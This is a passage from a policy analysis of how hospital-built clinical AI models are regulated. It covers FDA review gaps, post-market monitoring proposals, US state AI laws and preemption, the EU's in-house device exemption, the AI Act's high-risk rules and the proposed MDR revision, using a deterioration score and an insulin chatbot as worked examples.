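Supporters can reply that the exam is only the first stage. Supervised practice would catch some failures the exam missed, and a board could withdraw a certificate everywhere at once, which is much faster than finding and disciplining hundreds of doctors. Examiners could also keep their questions secret and ask each one in several forms. These measures answer much of the objection, but only if the supervising doctors check the model's work carefully. If a doctor approves 60 of the model's notes in an hour, the board probably learns very little about the model.

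Oversight of clinical AI could follow the same two steps as oversight of doctors. A state license allows a doctor to practice, but each hospital still checks the doctor's record and decides which procedures he or she may perform there. For AI, a national body would certify a company's language model for general clinical work, and each hospital would then validate its adapted version on its own patients.

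It is less clear what would happen when the hospital changes the certified model. If its engineers train the model further on 200,000 discharge notes, they may improve its summaries but weaken its knowledge of drug interactions. Repeating the exam after every round of training would be expensive, but without a new exam the certificate would describe a model the hospital no longer uses. A short retest on the most dangerous tasks might be a workable compromise. The readmission score has only one task, so there is little reason to give it a general exam.

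### Tools that the FDA never reviews

In a 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet Digital Health, MIT researchers discussed decision-support tools that the FDA has not reviewed. Many hospital-built models are in this group, either because the Cures Act excludes them from the definition of a device or because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

Reviewing all of these models would take the FDA years. If each of the nearly 500 health systems and teaching hospitals in the Association of American Medical Colleges used only five unreviewed models, about a tenth of the number Duke manages, there would be about 2,500. The FDA authorized 295 AI devices in 2025. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than eight years, even if companies submitted nothing in the meantime. Hospitals would also retrain many of the models before the FDA reviewed them.

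To address concerns about unreviewed tools, Congress could require some scrutiny short of a full FDA review. It could make hospitals list every model on a public register, along with any local test results. That would be fairly cheap and would let outsiders see which models nobody has tested, but it would not stop a hospital from using a bad model.

### Targeted monitoring

The Paragon Health Institute, a free-market think tank, would rely on monitoring after launch, with the FDA and private parties sharing the work. Manufacturers and health care providers would take part voluntarily, so they would need an incentive, and the cost would have to stay low. Paragon therefore wants to limit the monitoring and concentrate on tools that are both unpredictable and risky. It points out that not all AI is unpredictable, and that errors by some unpredictable devices are unlikely to cause serious harm.

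The insulin chatbot would clearly qualify. The readmission score would not, because it always gives the same answer for the same facts and its errors do limited harm. Few hospitals could afford to monitor every model closely, so a hospital could leave the score unmonitored and spend the money on checking the chatbot.

But predictable software can still become less accurate as the patient population changes. The 24-hour deterioration score, for example, could start missing patients if the hospital opened a transplant unit. A rule based only on whether the software itself is unpredictable would not cover this case. Paragon could fix the problem by counting changes in the patient population as a source of unpredictability, but many more models would then need monitoring.

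A second weakness of voluntary reporting is that hospitals with good monitoring and good results have the most reason to take part, so the FDA would hear least from the hospitals with the worst problems. Paragon would presumably answer that a mandatory system can also produce poor data, since staff who resent a burdensome report fill it in carelessly. This is true, but it is a better reason to keep reports short than to make them optional when a tool can kill someone.

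Hospitals that build their own models have different incentives from vendors. A vendor needs its customers' data to learn how its product performs, and the customers may see little reason to help. A hospital already has the data for its own model but lacks a reason to tell anyone else how the model performs, so a voluntary system would have to provide one. For example, Congress could give hospitals some protection from penalties if they report failures promptly.

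### State laws and federal preemption

States are acting without waiting for any of these plans. State legislators had introduced more than 250 AI-related bills in 2025 by May, according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* (2025). Most such bills never become law. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) found that most AI regulations apply across all sectors and don't mention health care, even though they affect it.

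The laws that matter for health care are mainly of four kinds:

- **Disclosure to patients.** An issue brief from the AMA gives Utah's SB 149 and California's AB 3030 as examples. The California law covers messages about a patient's care that generative AI writes. They must carry a notice, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them.
- **Duties of developers and deployers.** Colorado's SB 205, which passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to give information to the organizations that use it, and requires those organizations to inform the people affected.
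- **Limits on health insurers.** California's SB 1120 restricts how a health plan may use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary.
- **Limits on AI in a clinician's role.** Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy on its own.

Most of these rules would not apply to a readmission score that prompts a nurse to phone the patient. The insulin chatbot would need California's notice because nobody reviews its texts before they go out. The insurer law would apply to an academic center only if it also ran a health plan.

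As passed in 2024, Colorado's law excuses an organization that both develops and deploys a system from writing the developer's documentation, unless it gives the system to an unaffiliated deployer. A hospital-built model could therefore have less documentation than a vendor's. A bill based on Gottlieb's plan would have to draw a similar line between local use and distribution. Hospitals could not treat Colorado's terms as settled, because legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it had taken effect.

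A federal framework would override state laws only where Congress intended it to or where complying with both was impossible. The preemption clause in existing device law, section 521 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, already bars states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from, or add to, federal requirements for that device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this clause blocks many state-law suits over devices with premarket approval. The Court had ruled in 1996 that clearance through the 510(k) route generally does not give manufacturers the same protection.

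This clause does little for a hospital-built model that the FDA has never reviewed, because there are hardly any specific federal requirements for a state rule to contradict. If Gottlieb's framework created such requirements, hospitals might argue that it also protected them from patients' lawsuits. Unless a bill addressed lawsuits explicitly, the courts would have to decide whether Congress had taken away patients' right to sue.

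Broadly overriding state AI laws has been politically difficult. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state statute by itself. A bill limited to hospital-built models might meet less resistance because it would affect few of the laws that states care about most.

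Congress could regulate hospital-built models the way CLIA regulates laboratories, by setting a federal minimum and letting states be stricter. New York, for example, reviews many laboratory-developed tests itself. But a health system with hospitals in three states might still have to follow three sets of rules, which is what the academic centers complain about now. Congress could instead set one national standard for testing and documenting the models and leave malpractice law to the states. A health system would then need only one validation process for all its sites, and an injured patient could still sue.

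## The European rule for devices that hospitals make for themselves

Since May 2021, Article 5(5) of the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) has exempted hospitals from most of a manufacturer's duties for devices they make and use themselves, if they meet a list of conditions. Any hospital can use the exemption, whether or not it has ties to a medical school.

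A company needs a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, to sell a medical device in the EU. For most devices above the lowest risk class, it must first satisfy a notified body, an independent and usually private organization that a national government has designated to assess devices. An in-house device doesn't need this assessment, according to Team-NB, the notified bodies' association. The hospital decides whether it meets the conditions, and the national regulator can ask to see its reasoning.

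The older EU directives exempted hospitals altogether, according to the British regulator, MHRA. Some people who build hospital equipment thought this was too lax. In IPEM's *Health Institution Exemption* (2019), a panel from the Institute of Physics and Engineering in Medicine saw a public health need for greater controls on what hospitals make. Hospital engineers would have had to do much of the extra work, which makes their support for controls somewhat more credible.

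### Which models qualify

The deterioration score, which estimates a ward patient's chance of needing intensive care within 24 hours, is a good model to test against the conditions. The EU's definition of a medical device covers software that predicts disease, and EU law has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision-support software. The score is therefore a device even if it shows the doctor its reasons. (The readmission score is a less clear case, because going back to the hospital isn't itself a disease.)

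The national regulators coordinate through the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), whose *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains how they interpret the conditions. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

The hospital must make and use the device within the same institution. A doctor may use the score remotely, for instance from home. But patients may not use an in-house device outside the hospital, so the insulin chatbot that texts patients after discharge would need a CE mark.

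This condition could cause trouble for academic medical centers. A health institution's main purpose must be patient care or public health, so most universities don't qualify. If a university and its hospital are separate legal entities and the university's engineers build the score, the hospital may not count as its maker. Moving the engineers onto the hospital's payroll might solve the problem, but it would be strange for patient safety to depend on who employs them.

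"Making" a device includes modifying an existing product to create a new device, or combining it with something else. A hospital that connects a company's general language model to its patient records and uses it to suggest diagnoses would probably be making an in-house device.

The exemption also excludes devices made on an "industrial scale", a term the regulation doesn't define. The MDCG would consider production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process case by case, and it advises hospitals not to make more devices than they need. Production volume is of little use for judging software, because one copy of the score can serve every ward. For laboratory tests, the group accepts that analyzing many patients' samples doesn't by itself make a test industrial. The same reasoning would presumably apply to a model that scores thousands of patients.

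A device's risk does not affect whether it qualifies for the exemption. A hospital could use it for software that sets chemotherapy doses, unless its government has restricted that type of in-house device.

### What the hospital has to write down

An in-house device must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation. The hospital has to identify the risks, including mistakes by users, reduce them, and keep reassessing whether the benefits outweigh them. For the deterioration score, the paperwork might look like this:

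| Condition | What the hospital records |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | Who may change the score, how the team tests each version, and who can switch it off |
| No suitable equivalent on the market | Which products the hospital considered, and why they don't meet its patients' needs |
| Documentation | The score's purpose, intended patients, design, training data and test results, and how the team built it |
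| Public declaration | The hospital's name and address, the score's name and intended use, and any safety requirement it doesn't fully meet, with reasons |
| Review of experience in use | Missed patients, false alarms and complaints, and what the team did about them |

The hospital must also make sure the score it runs matches the documentation and give the regulator information on request. If the team retrains the score, it should evaluate and document any critical change, but it doesn't need a notified body's approval. This may be the exemption's biggest advantage for a model that needs retraining every six months.

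The hardest condition is usually that the hospital must justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance. MDCG gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the commercial devices are only for adults.

Suppose a company already sells a CE-marked deterioration score. The hospital runs both scores silently on the same patients, with each set to flag the same number of patients. Of every 15 patients who later need intensive care, both scores flag 5, only the hospital's flags another 3, and only the company's flags another 1. The hospital's score catches 8 of the 15 and the company's catches 6. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the hospital would need about 115 patients who later need intensive care. If its wards have 20 such patients a month, the comparison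 will take almost six months. The company also has to agree to it.

Hospitals may not have to go this far. The MDCG suggests checking the EU's device database and information from manufacturers and conferences. That is much cheaper, but a company's own figures can be a poor guide to how well its product will work at a particular hospital, as Michigan found with Epic's first sepsis model.

If the hospital shows that its score catches 8 of 15 patients and the company's catches only 6, it has a good case, because the guidance lets it define its patients' needs as a specified level of performance. The exception in the FDA's 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests was stricter, because the prospect of better performance was not enough to qualify for it.

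The guidance also lets a hospital argue that a product isn't equivalent on technical grounds, which include how the device works. This might be an easier way for a hospital to justify its own score, because it could point out that a company's score uses a different algorithm, even if that score is just as accurate. A strict regulator would probably reject the argument, since patients need an accurate warning rather than a particular algorithm, but the regulator might never ask the hospital for its justification.

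### If a second hospital wants the score

A hospital may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity, even for free. Several hospitals can count as one entity if they have the same organizer, organizational number and quality management system, so a large hospital group can use one score at many sites. Two separate institutions can't share a score, even if they are in the same building. Legal boundaries are a poor guide to risk, because patients can also differ between hospitals with one owner.

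The first hospital can still explain to the second how it built the score, because the MDCG does not consider a written procedure for making a device to be a device. The second hospital could then train its own version on its own patients, which takes more work than copying the software but fits the score to those patients. It is less clear whether the first hospital could send a list of the trained weights, because for a simple score they would fit on one page and be nearly the whole product.

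The first hospital might instead run the score on the second hospital's records and send back the results. Hospitals are allowed to share patients' samples and the results of in-house tests. Scoring a record seems similar, but the guidance doesn't address it directly. Otherwise, someone has to get a CE mark for the score.

### If a company starts to sell an equivalent

The hospital doesn't have to stop using its score as soon as an equivalent product gets a CE mark. According to the MDCG, the original justification remains valid, but the hospital should review it. If the product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should start moving to it, though the guidance sets no deadline.

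The product also has to be available to the hospital in its own country. The guidance doesn't discuss whether a product counts as available if the hospital can't afford it. It does exclude devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons, so a hospital probably couldn't keep its own score only because the company's product costs more.

This protects companies that pay for a notified body's assessment from the unequal rules that American makers of test kits complain about. It also means that an outside body has assessed the software patients eventually get. But a hospital may have to give up a score its staff know well for one that is no better. If the hospital's own researchers form a company and get a CE mark for a score they developed there, the hospital could be expected to buy it from the company.

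### How well the rule has worked

There seems to be little published evidence on how many hospitals use the exemption for software, what it costs them, or whether it makes patients safer. The public declarations could help, but they may be spread across hundreds of hospital websites. The MDCG's template for them covers each device's name, risk class and purpose, and whether it meets the safety requirements, but not how accurate it is. The FDA's published summary for Bayesian Health's sepsis software did include its accuracy.

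The rule also leaves a lot to each country, so a hospital that follows one country's practice may not satisfy another's regulator. National law can affect which organizations count as health institutions, what a legal entity is, and whether a hospital must notify the regulator or report incidents. Ireland's regulator, HPRA, has a procedure for hospitals to notify it of their in-house devices. Norway follows the EU's device rules without being a member, and its regulator, Legemiddelverket, emphasizes that a hospital must meet every condition and recommends that it record how it concluded that it does.

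Hospitals' main objections are to the paperwork and the ban on transfers. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents European medical societies, supports easing both, including for software. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has accepted that some of the administrative burden is unnecessary. This is decent evidence that the complaint is real, but it doesn't show how large the burden is. If most of the work goes into testing the score and watching for errors, removing it would save money but make patients less safe. Dropping the requirement to describe the room where the programmers work would do less harm.

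In an earlier paper, BioMed Alliance (2026) also asked the EU to let patients use in-house devices, such as a molded cup for a person with a disability, outside the hospital. That seems reasonable for a cup, but the same change could let a hospital send patients home with its insulin chatbot without an outside assessment. Lawmakers would need to treat software separately or limit the change to low-risk devices.

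The biggest weakness is that nobody outside the hospital has to look at the score before doctors use it. A regulator may inspect the hospital, but the regulation doesn't require regular inspections like those American laboratories get under CLIA. Duke's committee also judges its own institution's models, but a European hospital at least has to publish a declaration and keep records that a regulator can demand.

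### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Their developers must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

The first applies to products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. An AI device is high-risk if the law requires a notified body or similar outside organization to assess it. An in-house device needs no such assessment, so it isn't high-risk on this ground, and MDCG (2025) lists it that way. Voluntary certification of the hospital's quality management system probably wouldn't change this, because the law still wouldn't require an outside assessment of the device.

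The same deterioration score could therefore be high-risk if the hospital buys it but not if the hospital builds it. This distinction has little to do with danger to patients, since an error in either version could harm them. The AI Act in effect relies on Article 5(5) to control the hospital's version, although that article's conditions are not specific to AI.

A system can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. Annex III of the AI Act lists these uses, which include triage of emergency patients. A hospital-built model that decides who should be seen first in the emergency department would therefore probably be high-risk, even though no notified body assesses it. Annex III probably doesn't cover a model that scores patients already on the wards.

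These duties don't apply yet because an amendment published in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the current dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital with its own triage model therefore has about a year to prepare. To offer the insulin chatbot, it would first need a CE mark, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would probably apply from August 2028.

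The Commission wanted to remove medical devices from most of the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The decision mattered much more to companies than to hospitals with in-house devices, because most in-house devices were not high-risk anyway.

### The proposed revision

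In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad revision of the device rules to reduce the burden on manufacturers and hospitals. In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the strict conditions for in-house devices would mostly stay, with some important exceptions:

| Issue | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a separate hospital | Not allowed | Allowed if public health, or patients' health or safety, justifies it |
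| An equivalent product appears | The hospital should start moving to it, with no fixed deadline | The hospital may keep its own device for up to 10 years |
| Documentation | Must cover the facility, manufacturing process, design and performance | Must be detailed enough to show that the device meets the safety requirements |

If one hospital gave its deterioration score to another, both would have to keep track of it, and the second would have to report any incident to the first, which would help the developers learn about failures elsewhere. But the new wording doesn't explicitly require the second hospital to test the score on its own patients before using it. The general safety requirements might imply such a test, but given the evidence on sepsis models, it would be better to require it explicitly.

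The 10-year period would start when the hospital becomes aware that a product on the market can meet its patients' needs, which gives the hospital a reason not to search thoroughly for one. Ten years is also a long time for software. A team that retrains its score every six months would produce about 20 versions in that time, and the proposal doesn't specify whether the twentieth would still count as the same device. If a retrained version counted as a new device, the hospital might have to justify it again when the commercial product is already on the market.

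The Commission would give laboratory tests more freedom. It would drop the condition about equivalent products for them because they are important in public health emergencies. According to a comparison by LabMed, a British laboratory medicine association, a hospital laboratory with the relevant accreditation could also cite it in its public declaration instead of declaring that each test meets the safety requirements. Data science teams have no comparable established accreditation.

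The proposal would also put some commercial software in a lower risk class. If that makes certification cheaper, companies may sell more products that compete with hospitals' own models. More hospitals would then have to compare their models with a commercial one, although the 10-year period would reduce the effect.

None of these changes is law yet. The Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Parliament also has to agree on a text with the Council, so the details could still change. In the meantime, hospitals have to follow the current conditions.

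### Great Britain

Great Britain still uses its own device regulations from 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. The British regulations exempt hospitals that make diagnostic tests for their own use, under certain conditions. For other devices, including most clinical software, the exemption rests on long-standing practice, and the government intends to put it into law, according to its *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated in January 2026. A British hospital with its own deterioration score is therefore somewhat like an American hospital under enforcement discretion, since both depend on policies that their regulators could change.
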